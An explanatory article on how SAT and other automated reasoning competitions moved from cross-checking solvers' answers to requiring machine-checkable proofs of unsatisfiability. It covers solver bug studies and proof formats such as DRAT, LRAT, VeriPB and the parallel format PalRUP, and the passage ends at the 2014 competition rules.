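# How automated reasoning competitions came to require checkable proofs, and what AI evaluation can take from them

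## What do solver competitions test, and why is "no solution exists" hard to believe?

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to settle questions of logic, such as whether a list of conditions can all hold at once or whether a conclusion follows from given assumptions. Researchers compare these programs in public competitions, most of which recur every year or two. The organisers gather a large set of problems, run every entrant on them under the same time limit, and rank the entrants mostly by how many they solve. Wrong answers make this ranking misleading, and organisers long had no reliable way to check the answer "no solution exists". Since 2013 the SAT Competition has required entrants in some or all of its tracks to back that answer with a proof that a separate program checks.

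*Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* (Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues), the report of an October 2025 seminar, lists fifteen competitions in the field. The SAT Competition covers the most basic problem, which the next paragraphs define. CASC, the CADE ATP System Competition, tests first-order provers, which are programs that try to derive a theorem from axioms in a richer logic with "for all" and "there exists". SMT-COMP (satisfiability modulo theories) uses formulas that mix basic logic with arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. In the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, the conditions are linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. SV-COMP tests tools that look for errors in C and Java programs, and its 2025 edition evaluated 62 of them.

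### The two answers

Propositional satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether true/false values can be given to variables so that a formula comes out true. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is itself a list of variables or negated variables, called literals, of which at least one must be true. Here is a formula with three variables and three clauses, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

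(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

Set a to true, b to false and c to true. The first clause holds because a is true, the second because c is true, and the third because b is false. These values form a satisfying assignment, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding the clauses (¬a ∨ b) and (a ∨ ¬b) forces a and b to take the same value. If both are false, the first clause fails. If both are true, the second clause forces c to be true, which makes the third fail. No assignment works, so the longer formula is unsatisfiable.

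A SAT solver is a program that decides such questions. It answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", or it gives up. A solver is sound if it never gives a wrong answer. Running out of time is a weakness, but it doesn't make a solver unsound.

A solver that answers "satisfiable" can print the assignment, and anyone can check it by going through the clauses once to confirm that each has a true literal. The assignment is a certificate, data that lets another program confirm the answer, and it is never longer than the list of variables. A bare "unsatisfiable" comes with no certificate. A sceptic could try all eight assignments of three variables, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a kind of certificate that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula, and many theorists doubt that one exists.

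Solvers avoid trying every assignment by using deduction to rule out huge blocks of assignments at once. A programming mistake in any of these deductions can rule out the block that contains the only solution. The program then prints the same one-word answer as it would after a correct search.

### What depends on the answer

The uncheckable answer is often the one people want. An engineer who asks whether a chip can ever reach a forbidden state can encode the question so that a satisfying assignment describes a way to reach it. "Satisfiable" then means that the design has a bug, which the engineer can reproduce from the assignment, and "unsatisfiable" means that the design is safe. *Proofs of Unsatisfiability* (Heule, 2016) names Intel and Microsoft among the users of solvers for hardware and software verification, and *Mechanically-Verified Validation of Satisfiability Solvers* (Wetzler,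 2013) adds the processor maker Centaur. According to *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere, 2010), a wrong answer from the solver can lead a verification tool to report a fault that does not exist or to pass a faulty system as correct. A false alarm wastes time, but a false pass is worse because nobody has a reason to look again.

One of Heule's examples shows the same asymmetry in mathematics. The Ramsey number R(4) is 18, the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either four who all know one another or four who are all strangers. To establish this with a solver, the problem is written as a formula with one variable for each pair of guests, true if the two know each other, and two clauses for each group of four, one forbidding four mutual acquaintances and the other forbidding four mutual strangers. For 17 guests, the formula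 has 136 variables and 4,760 clauses and is satisfiable. The satisfying assignment describes a party that anyone can inspect, which shows that 17 guests are too few. For 18 guests, the formula has 153 variables and 6,120 clauses and is unsatisfiable, so there is no assignment to inspect, and this half of the theorem depends on the solver being correct.

According to Heule, a solver takes weeks to settle R(4), but only a second if someone first adds constraints that discard cases differing only in how the guests are numbered. A mistake in these constraints could make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and the solver's output would look the same. Heule concludes that a mathematical result needs a stronger justification than a solver's yes or no.

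### Solvers that gave wrong answers

This worry would be only theoretical if solvers were reliable. In 2009, Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere checked their reliability with fuzz testing, which runs a program on many random inputs to try to break it. They started with SMT solvers and showed that the method worked on them. A year later, with Florian Lonsing, they applied it to SAT solvers and to solvers for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which extend SAT with "for all" and "there exists".

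Brummayer and colleagues tested the programs that had competed in the SAT Competitions of 2007 and 2009. They wrote three formula generators, aiming for moderate difficulty because formulas that are too easy exercise little of a solver's code and ones that are too hard slow the testing. The simplest generator produced random clauses of three literals each, in proportions known to give fairly hard problems. Another arranged the variables in layers, so that clauses mostly linked neighbours, to imitate the structure of industrial problems. The last generated random logic circuits and translated them into clauses. Each generator produced 10,000 formulas, and each solver had thirty seconds per formula.

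| Contest the solvers came from | Solvers tested | Solvers with defects | Solvers with a wrong satisfiable/unsatisfiable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition 2007 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| SAT Competition 2009 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

(The 13 include an original and a repaired version of one solver, Barcelogic, and both had defects.)

Some of the defective programs had ranked highly in competition. RSat, which crashed, had come first in the industrial category in 2007. PicoSAT, second in that category, and March_ks, second in the category for random formulas, gave wrong verdicts. MiraXTv3, a multi-threaded solver, answered "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" to the same formula depending on how the computer scheduled its threads, so even running it twice was not a reliable test.

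The researchers then cut the failing formulas down automatically, removing pieces for as long as the failure persisted. One PicoSAT failure shrank from more than a thousand clauses to four:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄)

The third clause makes x₂ true, after which the first two require x₁ to be both false and true. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, but PicoSAT printed a solution with x₁, x₂ and x₃ true. March_ks made a similar mistake on a formula with three variables and five clauses, and added a message that it had verified the solution. These mistakes are harmless in a contest because a few lines of code can test a printed assignment, but a solver that wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" gives no assignment to test.

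The 2009 solvers did better. Two crashed, one printed invalid assignments, and no two disagreed about whether a formula was satisfiable. This may partly reflect improvement across the field, but the test was short, at one and a half to three hours per generator. Different generators also missed different bugs. In the 2007 batch, only the layered formulas exposed Barcelogic's wrong verdicts, and only the circuits exposed PicoSAT's. Other generators, or a longer run, might well have found more bugs.

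Later work found similar problems in solvers for MaxSAT, a harder variant in which the program must satisfy as many clauses as possible. Calling a MaxSAT solution optimal means claiming that no better one exists, which is hard to check for the same reason as a claim that no solution exists. In 100 hours of fuzzing, Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, found failures in almost all of 43 solvers from recent contests, ranging from crashes and severe slowdowns to wrong claims about the optimum. They published the failing inputs, reduced in size, as a test suite. The 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation made the suite compulsory for entrants, and average failure rates fell by more than half. Such testing is clearly worth doing, but it cannot show that a solver's answer to a new problem is correct.

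### Checking solvers against one another

Before proofs became compulsory, contests checked solvers by comparing their answers. *Checking results and outputs* (Le Berre, 2002) sets out the rules of the 2002 SAT Competition, which labelled a solver "buggy" only if it answered "unsatisfiable" on a formula that was already known to be satisfiable or for which another entrant found a solution during the contest. A buggy solver could not win an award. In 2009, the competition's results page, *SAT 2009 Competition* (SAT Competition, 2009), still warned that "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable". A program had verified every satisfying assignment, but the organisers had checked unsatisfiable answers only by confirming that no other solver had found a solution. *SAT 2011 Competition* (SAT Competition, 2011) repeated the warning.

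Hardware model checking shows what this safeguard catches and what it can miss. A hardware model checker decides whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state, and in the field's contest "unsatisfiable" means that it cannot. According to Wetzler, the 2011 and 2012 winners of this contest produced contradictory results. SuperProve, from the University of California, Berkeley, won the main track in 2011; HWMCC (2011) lists it first both overall and on unsatisfiable problems.

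The contest's mailing list describes several contradictions between entrants. After *HWMCC'12 results announced* (Biere, 2012) reported the 2012 results, Robert Brayton of Berkeley went through the problems on which entrants had disagreed. Many came from a collection for which a different type of model checker had already worked out the expected answers, so Brayton could see who was right on those. The entry pdthrd11 had declared seven problems unsatisfiable although the forbidden state was reachable in all of them. The entry suprove11, judging by its name the previous year's SuperProve, had wrongly reported that the forbidden state was reachable in a problem that was safe. Brayton added that the developers had fixed the bug responsible some months earlier.

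Brayton's list also includes a correct answer that is more troubling than the wrong ones. On a problem called beembrptwo1b2, pdthrd11 was the only entrant to answer "unsatisfiable". It answered after 14 seconds, about as fast as it had given the wrong answers, and Brayton suspected that the same bug was responsible. A broken program had probably earned a point by luck, and only the outside record showed that its answer was right. If the forbidden state had been reachable and no other entrant had found the path to it, a false answer would have counted as a unique success.

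Comparing solvers' answers works best on problems that many entrants solve, but those problems do least to separate the winner from the rest. A strong solver stands out on problems that no other entrant solves, where there is no other answer to compare with its own.

Even when many solvers agree, their answers are not independent. The 2009 SAT Competition had a track for "hacks", which were modified copies of the openly available solver MiniSat. Fichte and colleagues record that near-clones and minor variants of other teams' systems still complicate competition scoring. Programs written from scratch may also share a mistake because their developers use the same published techniques, and Wetzler and Heule both observe that errors in an implementation often point to errors in the underlying idea.

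Suppose that each of ten solvers wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" for one satisfiable formula in a thousand. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong together on about one such formula in 10³⁰. But if nine of them share the routine that contains the fault, those nine will be wrong together on one in a thousand, and the vote will be nine to one for the wrong answer. For a satisfiable SAT formula, the tenth solver can still prove its answer correct by printing its assignment. It could not have done so in the QBF tests of Brummayer and colleagues, who relied on the majority because results were much harder to validate. If at least 90 per cent of the solvers agreed, they classed the others as incorrect, which in this example would include the one correct solver.

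They also skipped any further check on a SAT formula when every solver reported it unsatisfiable, since it was "highly unlikely that all solvers are wrong". This shortcut is reasonable when the aim is to find bugs, but it means their counts of faulty solvers are minimums, because they would have missed any error that all the solvers shared.

Organisers knew of the gap. In November 2011, after a glitch in another track of the hardware contest, Biere (2011), in *enforcing witnesses*, proposed that a "satisfiable" answer should score only if the tool also supplied evidence for it, and that a tool whose evidence was wrong should be excluded from the official ranking. Jason Baumgartner replied that this would deal with one class of errors, but that wrong "unsatisfiable" answers might be very hard to rule out because a tool may combine several quite different methods to reach them. The problem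 persisted. According to a footnote in the results of HWMCC (2024), SuperCAR, which won a bronze medal, had reported satisfiable and unsatisfiable inconsistently.

Wetzler argues against relying on proving the solvers themselves correct. Someone would have to verify every important search technique in a solver, probably making it slower, then repeat the work for every other solver and whenever a developer had a new idea. Wetzler's alternative leaves the solver unverified but makes it write down a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer. A single checker could then serve many solvers, and since it would need only a few techniques, it might be simple enough to prove correct.

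## What does a proof of unsatisfiability contain, and how is it checked?

A proof of unsatisfiability is a series of small steps that leads from the clauses of a formula to the empty clause, which has no literals. No assignment can satisfy the empty clause, so a formula that leads to it has no solution. Proof formats differ in the steps they allow and in how much the solver must write down about each step. More detail makes a proof easier to check but harder for the solver to produce. Proofs in the earliest formats were so hard to produce that few solver developers supported them.

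### Resolution

The oldest of these formats rests on a single rule, resolution. From two clauses (x ∨ A) and (¬x ∨ B), where A and B stand for any further literals, the rule derives (A ∨ B). If x is false, some literal in A must be true, and if x is true, some literal in B must be. Here is a small unsatisfiable formula with numbered clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Resolving clauses 1 and 2 on y gives x, and resolving clauses 3 and 4 on y gives ¬x. Resolving these two results gives the empty clause, which completes the proof. A checker only has to compare each new clause with its two parents.

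The hard part is getting a solver to write such a proof. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. They assign trial values to variables, work out what follows, and on reaching a contradiction add a "learned" clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. One learned clause can stand for hundreds of resolution steps. To write out all of those steps, the solver has to record which earlier clauses went into each learned clause and keep that record even for clauses it has stopped using.

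*Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs*, by Heule, Hunt and Wetzler, measured the burden of recording links between clauses on problems from the 2009 SAT Competition. Each learned clause that the final proof needed typically had 300 to 400 links to earlier clauses. Recording the links increased the memory use of the solver PicoSAT a hundredfold on several problems. While recording them, PicoSAT solved 81 unsatisfiable problems within 900 seconds each, while the solver Glucose, which wrote a simpler kind of proof, solved 123. With ten times as long, PicoSAT solved 101 and usually ran out of memory on the rest. Some of this gap comes from PicoSAT's older search methods, but no leading solver of the time could store the links. It was also hard to work out what the links should be for some of the newer simplification techniques.

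### Clausal proofs and reverse unit propagation

In 2003, Evguenii Goldberg and Yakov Novikov proposed clausal proofs, in which the solver writes down only the learned clauses, in order, and the checker works out why each one holds. Solvers already store clauses, so they can copy each one to a file as they learn it. Heule and colleagues added this to Glucose with about 40 lines of code, and to PicoSAT with 10.

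The checker relies on unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true. Setting it to true may force a literal in another clause, and so on, until no more literals are forced or every literal in some clause is false, which is a conflict. A clause C has the reverse unit propagation (RUP) property with respect to a formula F if assuming every literal of C is false and propagating through F leads to a conflict.

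A conflict means that no assignment can satisfy F while making C false, so the checker can add C to the formula without losing any solutions. According to the lecture course *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025), all the clauses that solvers learn from conflicts have this property, as do almost all the clauses that the widely used solver CaDiCaL produces in its standard configuration.

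For the four-clause formula, a clausal proof needs only two lines, the clause x and then the empty clause. To check the first line, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals in clause 2 false. This is a conflict, so the checker accepts x as clause 5. The empty clause has no literals to assume false, so the checker propagates through the five clauses it now has. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and both literals in clause 4 are then false. This is again a conflict, so the checker accepts the empty clause and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

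The proof cannot omit its first line, clause 5. All four original clauses have two literals, so without clause 5 there is no unit clause from which to start propagation. The empty clause therefore does not have the RUP property with respect to the original formula, even though it follows from it. A solver's learned clauses provide intermediate steps, each of which can be checked by simple propagation using the original clauses and those learned earlier.

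The same example shows how a checker catches a false claim. Without clause 4, setting x and y to true satisfies the formula. If a faulty solver still produced the two-line proof, the first line would pass, because it uses only clauses 1 and 2. On the second line, propagation would set x and y to true and stop without a conflict, so the checker would reject the proof.

### Hints

Propagation is quick with four clauses, but industrial formulas can have millions. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) points out that checking a single added clause may take thousands of propagation steps, and that the slowest part is finding the next clause with only one possible literal. The paper's format, LRAT, removes this search. Every clause has a number, and each added clause comes with hints that list, in order, the clauses the checker should use.

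LRAT files write the variables as numbers too, with a minus sign for negation and a 0 to end each list. With x as 1 and y as 2, the proof looks like this:

| LRAT line | New clause | Hints | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 1 0 1 2 0 | number 5: x | 1, 2 | Assumes x false; clause 1 gives y; clause 2 fails |
| 6 0 5 3 4 0 | number 6: empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 gives x; clause 3 gives y; clause 4 fails |

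*Efficient Proof Checking* (Pollitt, 2023) gives a slightly longer LRAT proof of the same formula, adding y as a separate clause before the empty clause. Both proofs are valid because the format does not require the shortest one.

For steps like these, an LRAT checker looks up the listed clauses in order instead of searching the formula. It confirms that each clause before the last has only one literal that can still be true, and that the last has none. If a hint is wrong, this check fails and the checker rejects the proof, so the program that supplies the hints doesn't have to be trustworthy. A solver can write a proof without hints, and a fast, unverified converter can add them afterwards. With the hints supplied, the final checker is simple enough that researchers have proved it correct.

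### Steps that do not follow from the formula

Some solving techniques add clauses that the formula does not imply, and RUP can never justify those. A common case is a definition. Suppose a solver wants a new variable z to stand for "a and b". It adds three clauses:

- z ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b
- ¬z ∨ a
- ¬z ∨ b

Because the original formula F does not mention z, a solution of F in which a and b are true remains a solution when z is false. That assignment violates the first of the new clauses, so F does not imply that clause. Adding the definition is still harmless, because any solution of F can be extended to satisfy the new clauses by setting z to true exactly when a and b are both true.

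The rule for such steps is called resolution asymmetric tautology, or RAT. A clause C has the RAT property with respect to F if it contains a literal l, called the pivot, such that for every clause D in F that contains ¬l, the clause C ∨ (D \ {¬l}) has the RUP property with respect to F. Here D \ {¬l} means D with ¬l removed. Every non-empty clause with the RUP property also has the RAT property.

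The three clauses of the definition pass this test in turn. For z ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, the pivot is z. No clause in F contains ¬z, so there is nothing to check. For ¬z ∨ a, the pivot is ¬z, and the only clause that contains z is the one just added. Combining the two gives ¬z ∨ a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b. This clause has the RUP property because it contains both a and ¬a, which cannot both be false. The same argument works for ¬z ∨ b, with b and ¬b.

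The rule is safe in general because any assignment that satisfies F but not C can be made to satisfy both by setting the pivot l to true. This change satisfies C and could only falsify clauses that contain ¬l. Let D be one of them. By the RAT condition, F implies C ∨ (D \ {¬l}), so the original assignment satisfied that combined clause. Every literal of C was false under that assignment, so some literal of D other than ¬l was true, and it is still true after the change. A RAT step may therefore remove some solutions, but if F had any, at least one remains.

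Definitions can make proofs far shorter. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which holds that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole takes only one. Resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with n, whereas proofs that may define new variables can stay reasonably small. Leading solvers have made little use of such definitions, though. *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) reports that no top solver in the previous two years' SAT Competitions had used a RAT step that went beyond RUP. Lammich, who develops verified checkers, later found only one exception among the top performers, in 2023.

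### Deletion

A proof in DRAT, the most widely used clausal format, is a list of instructions that each either add a clause with the RAT property or delete an existing clause. The D stands for deletion. An earlier format, DRUP, also allowed deletion, but every clause it added had to have the RUP property.

Solvers discard most of their learned clauses as they go because a long list slows propagation. A checker that only adds clauses soon has far more to search than the solver did. Heule and colleagues found that checking large proofs this way could take ten to a hundred times as long as solving. Deletion instructions in the proof let the checker drop each clause when the solver does, but they roughly double the length of the file.

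A DRAT checker accepts deletions without justification, since removing a clause cannot eliminate a solution. A deletion might make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, but then the proof would never reach the empty clause. Deletion also affects which RAT steps are valid, because the RAT condition covers every clause that currently contains ¬l, and removing one leaves fewer to check.

Checkers save more time by working backwards. The checker starts from the empty clause and moves towards the beginning of the proof, marking the clauses that each step it checks used. It skips every learned clause without a mark, because the derivation of the empty clause doesn't depend on it. However, the checker cannot start until the solver has finished, and its code is more complicated.

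### What the proofs cost

With deletion and backward checking, Heule and colleagues checked all 123 Glucose proofs within 900 seconds each. The 80 easiest took about as long to check as to solve, and the next 25 took about twice as long. With DRAT, checking still typically took twice as long as solving. In *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication*, Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) regard much of this work as wasted, because the checker has to reconstruct derivations that the solver already had.

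The FRAT format makes hints optional, so solver developers can supply them where this is easy and leave the rest to a converter. With FRAT, the median time to produce the final LRAT proof was more than 84 per cent lower than with a DRAT toolchain, and the median peak memory was more than 94 per cent lower.

Pollitt and colleagues went further and made CaDiCaL write complete LRAT proofs itself. Developers had long thought this too complicated for a leading solver. The work took around two months, much of it spent on techniques that simplify the formula during the search. They compared three routes to a checked result on 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition:

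| Format the solver writes | Average time added to solving by the whole process |
|---|---|
| DRAT | 180% |
| FRAT | 125% |
| LRAT | 30% |

The process includes writing the proof, converting or trimming it, and running a verified checker. Checking an LRAT proof was much faster than finding it. The FRAT figure may make that format look somewhat worse than it is, because Pollitt and colleagues moved the FRAT code to a newer version of CaDiCaL without fixing the code's known problems. In one case, the FRAT converter needed nearly ten hours for a 400-megabyte proof from a family of problems that CaDiCaL solved in under ten minutes.

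Writing LRAT instead of DRAT slowed the solver by about 5 per cent. The test discarded the output, so this figure excludes the time needed to store the larger LRAT files. Solvers also write many clauses that the proof does not need. A trimming program that removes every clause the empty clause does not depend on often cut the proofs to between a half and a third of their original size, and some to one per cent.

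For hard mathematical problems, the files can still be enormous. One such problem is whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. The proof that it is impossible for 7,825 takes up 200 terabytes, according to *25 years of SAT* (Biere, 2022).

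### Proofs with inequalities

DRAT works well for ordinary clause learning, but some powerful techniques do not operate on clauses. One uses parity constraints, which require an odd (or even) number of variables to be true. A solver can combine these constraints by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving systems of linear equations. But a parity constraint on ten variables becomes 512 clauses when written directly, and each elimination step becomes a long resolution proof. Baek and colleagues report that entrants in SAT competitions turned this technique off because writing the proof was too difficult or cancelled out the gain in speed.

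The proof checker VeriPB uses a richer language, pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 for false and 1 for true. The negation ¬x is written as 1 − x, so the clause x ∨ ¬y ∨ z becomes x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1. The basic proof method, cutting planes, has three operations: using the facts that x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, adding inequalities after multiplying them by positive whole numbers, and dividing an inequality by a positive whole number, rounding up. Rounding is valid because the variables take only whole values.

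The earlier four-clause formula has a short proof of this kind. Clauses 1 and 2 become x + y ≥ 1 and x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. Their sum is 2x + 1 ≥ 2, or 2x ≥ 1. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives x ≥ 1. In the same way, clauses 3 and 4 give 1 − x ≥ 1. Adding the two results gives 1 ≥ 2, which is false, so the formula has no solution.

Counting arguments also become easy. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, adding the eleven inequalities that require each pigeon to have at least one hole shows that the total number of placements is at least 11. Adding the ten inequalities that allow each hole at most one pigeon shows that the same total is at most 10. Adding these two results gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

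### Symmetry breaking

Symmetry breaking is harder for DRAT to handle. It adds constraints to discard solutions that are rearrangements of others, and it was constraints like these that made the Ramsey party problem so much faster to solve. Like definitions, they do not follow from the formula. They are safe only if they keep at least one solution from each group of equivalent ones.

The argument for RAT relies on repairing a solution by changing a single variable, but a symmetry can move many variables at once. Researchers had found ways to handle simple swaps of two variables in DRAT, but Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues (2022) explain in *Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* that the known methods could not handle even a rotation of three. Nobody knew whether DRAT could express symmetry breaking efficiently in general.

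The trouble with rotations shows up in a small example. Suppose that a formula stays the same when x takes the value of y, y that of z, and z that of x. Read each assignment to x, y and z as a binary number, so that 110 means x and y are true and z is false. To break the symmetry, a solver can require that an assignment be no larger than its rotated version:

4y + 2z + x ≥ 4x + 2y + z

The assignment 100 violates this constraint, and one rotation turns it into 001, which satisfies it. The assignment 110 needs two rotations, because the first gives 101, which still violates the constraint, and the second gives 011, which satisfies it. A RAT-style rule needs one fixed repair that always produces an assignment satisfying the new constraint, but here the number of rotations depends on the starting assignment.

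VeriPB's dominance rule requires less. The proof first declares an order on assignments, such as comparing them as binary numbers. VeriPB then keeps constraints in two sets. The core begins as the original formula, and the derived set holds most of what the proof adds. To add a constraint C under this rule, the proof must supply a transformation that can be applied to any assignment that satisfies both sets but violates C. The transformed assignment must satisfy the core and come strictly earlier in the order. For optimisation problems, its objective value must also be no worse.

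The transformed assignment may still violate C or an earlier derived constraint. VeriPB's rules guarantee that for any solution of the core, some solution at least as early in the order also satisfies the derived constraints. If that solution violates C, the transformation applies again. Each round moves strictly earlier, and there are only finitely many assignments, so the process must end at a solution that satisfies everything. The checker only has to verify that one step always moves to an earlier assignment, as from 110 to 101, without running the whole process. Constraints for different symmetries can also be added one after another without revisiting the earlier ones.

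The dominance rule requires more care with deletion. Suppose a formula's only constraint is that p is true, and a proof could delete p from the core while keeping a derived copy. The dominance rule could then add ¬p, using the transformation that sets p to false, because this gives an earlier assignment and the core no longer contains a constraint that rules it out. The derived constraints p and ¬p contradict each other, so a satisfiable formula would have a "proof" of unsatisfiability. VeriPB therefore allows unjustified deletions from the core only when the derived set is empty.

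Bogaerts and colleagues tested the method on 1,089 SAT Competition problems from 2016 to 2020 in which the program BreakID had found a symmetry. Writing the proof slowed the symmetry-breaking stage by at most 32 per cent on 99 per cent of the problems. Checking was slower, and VeriPB verified only 671 of the solver's 721 results, even though it had 100,000 seconds for each problem and the solver had 5,000. The solver needed the added symmetry constraints to solve 84 of the problems, and VeriPB verified 81 of those results.

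Writing and checking these proofs was slow partly because the coefficients in the ordering constraint double with each further variable, so they become huge when a symmetry moves many variables. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) describes a way to avoid these large numbers by adding helper variables to the definition of the order. In its experiments, writing and checking became orders of magnitude faster, though checking can still take much longer than the symmetry breaking.

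Not every solver needs the extra power. VeriPB can express any DRAT proof after simple changes of notation, but *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) sees no real reason to switch if DRAT already captures a solver's reasoning efficiently. VeriPB is also stricter. DRAT checkers typically fill in missing single-literal clauses without reporting it, but VeriPB does not fill them in.

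### Proofs from thousands of processors

The fastest solvers for hard problems now run on many processor cores. Each core searches in its own way and passes useful learned clauses to the others. A clause learned on one core may depend on clauses from dozens of others, so no core has a complete proof. One earlier solution gathers all the necessary steps into a single file after the search. On 1,520 cores, assembling this file took about as long as solving, and checking it took about twice as long. Another solution checks every step while the solver runs, which takes much less computation but leaves no proof to check later.

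*A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) presents PalRUP, a format that keeps the proof in separate files, one per solver thread. Each thread writes RUP steps with hints to its file and marks every clause it received from another thread as an import. Checking also runs in parallel. Each checker goes through one file, provisionally accepts the imports, and sends each one to the checker for the thread that produced the clause. That checker confirms that the clause appears in its own file as a checked step.

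This alone would not rule out circular reasoning. Thread A could derive a clause from one it imported from thread B, while B derived its clause from A's. Each file would look correct, and each import would match a real step. PalRUP prevents this by requiring every new clause to have a higher number than all the clauses in its hints, so no clause can depend on itself, even indirectly. The numbers also identify the thread that produced each clause, because with p threads, thread i uses only numbers that leave remainder i when divided by p.

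Götz and colleagues ran the parallel solver on the 400 problems of the 2025 SAT Competition and compared it with CaDiCaL running on a single core. The parallel solver had 300 seconds per problem, and CaDiCaL had 5,000.

| Solver | Cores | Median proof size (GiB) | Largest proof (GiB) | Average checking time relative to solving, for runs over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL with LRAT | 1 | 0.5 | 14.1 | not given |
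| PalRUP | 48 | 3.4 | 54.2 | 11% |
| PalRUP | 768 | 33.4 | 797.0 | 29% |
| PalRUP | 3,072 | 128.4 | 2,011.3 | 48% |

Writing the proofs increased solving time by 13 to 24 per cent. At the largest scale, the solver produced about 5 GiB of proof per second. The biggest proof, about 2 TiB, came from a formula with only 273 variables. Solving the formula took 258 seconds, and checking the proof took 127. The files are so large partly because PalRUP keeps every step of every thread, including steps that the final result never uses.

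Checking a proof at this scale requires a machine about as large as the one that solved the problem, and few outsiders have one. The PalRUP checker also hasn't been proved correct yet, but Götz and colleagues built it from three small sequential programs to make that feasible.

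## How did the SAT Competition make proofs compulsory?

The SAT Competition first asked for proofs in a side event without prizes. *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) describes a Certified Unsat Track. Allen Van Gelder organised it and expected it to run much like an earlier one in 2007. Solvers received only unsatisfiable problems and had to produce output that another program could verify. Entrants could submit checkers as well as solvers, and the track accepted several proof formats.

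The organisers expected RUP to be the most popular format because developers could add it to an existing solver fairly easily. Järvisalo and colleagues wrote that only practical experience would show whether the proofs would stay within the limits on file size and checking time.

The main track of the same contest required no proofs, so developers who wanted to win had little reason to work on them.

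### The first compulsory proofs

This changed in 2013, when the organisers announced that the "UNSAT tracks" would require certificates. *SAT Competition 2013* (Balint, Belov and colleagues, 2013) describes the kind of failure they wanted to prevent. Because of a bug, a solver had wrongly declared eight formulas from one family unsatisfiable, taking less than 1.6 seconds for each. No other solver had solved any of the eight, so there were no other answers to compare with the false ones.

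The new tracks covered application problems, hard combinatorial problems (such as puzzles) and random formulas. They ran alongside tracks that mixed satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems and still required no proofs. A developer could enter a fast version of a solver in a mixed track and a proof-writing version in a certified track.

The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) describes three formats that entrants could choose from. TraceCheck was based on resolution, DRUP was the clausal format with deletion, and BDRUP was a variant for solvers that split a problem into branches. The organisers warned that resolution proofs could exceed the 100 GB space limit and that making a solver produce them was hard. Producing RUP proofs typically took only ten lines of code, but checking them might take too long. *Certified UNSAT* (2014) reports that all the entrants chose a format based on RUP.

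The SAT Competition's *Winners per category* lists the full 2013 scores, which give a rough idea of how much the proof requirement lowered different solvers' results. The table compares two solvers that entered tracks both with and without the requirement. The figures without proofs are each solver's score in the mixed track minus its score on the satisfiable problems. The comparison assumes that the certified track used the same 150 unsatisfiable problems.

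| Solver | Problem type | Unsatisfiable problems solved without proofs | Solved with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Application | 98 | 94 |
| Glucose | Hard combinatorial | 93 | 91 |
| Lingeling | Application | 112 | 48 |
| Lingeling | Hard combinatorial | 85 | 15 |

Glucose lost very little and won the certified application track. Lingeling won the mixed application track but came tenth of eleven in the certified one, probably because it relied on techniques for which it could not write proofs, such as the Gaussian elimination that later entrants also turned off. If writing the proof files had been the main cause, Glucose should have done badly too.

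The organisers disqualified several solvers that year for wrong answers, all in tracks without proofs. The disqualified solvers included two versions of the parallel solver pcasso and a version of the solver Riss3g that had the fourth-highest score in the mixed track for hard combinatorial problems. Another version of Riss3g won the certified track for hard combinatorial problems. Entrants in the certified tracks may have made fewer mistakes because they used fewer complicated techniques, or because their developers could run the checker before submitting.

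### From separate tracks to the whole Main track

In 2014 the organisers accepted only DRAT, because some leading solvers used techniques that RUP could not validate. Every DRUP proof is also a valid DRAT proof, so existing entrants did not have to change anything. A few runs that year produced proofs larger than the 100 GB of local storage, so later contests also accepted a binary version of DRAT, which takes about a third of the space.

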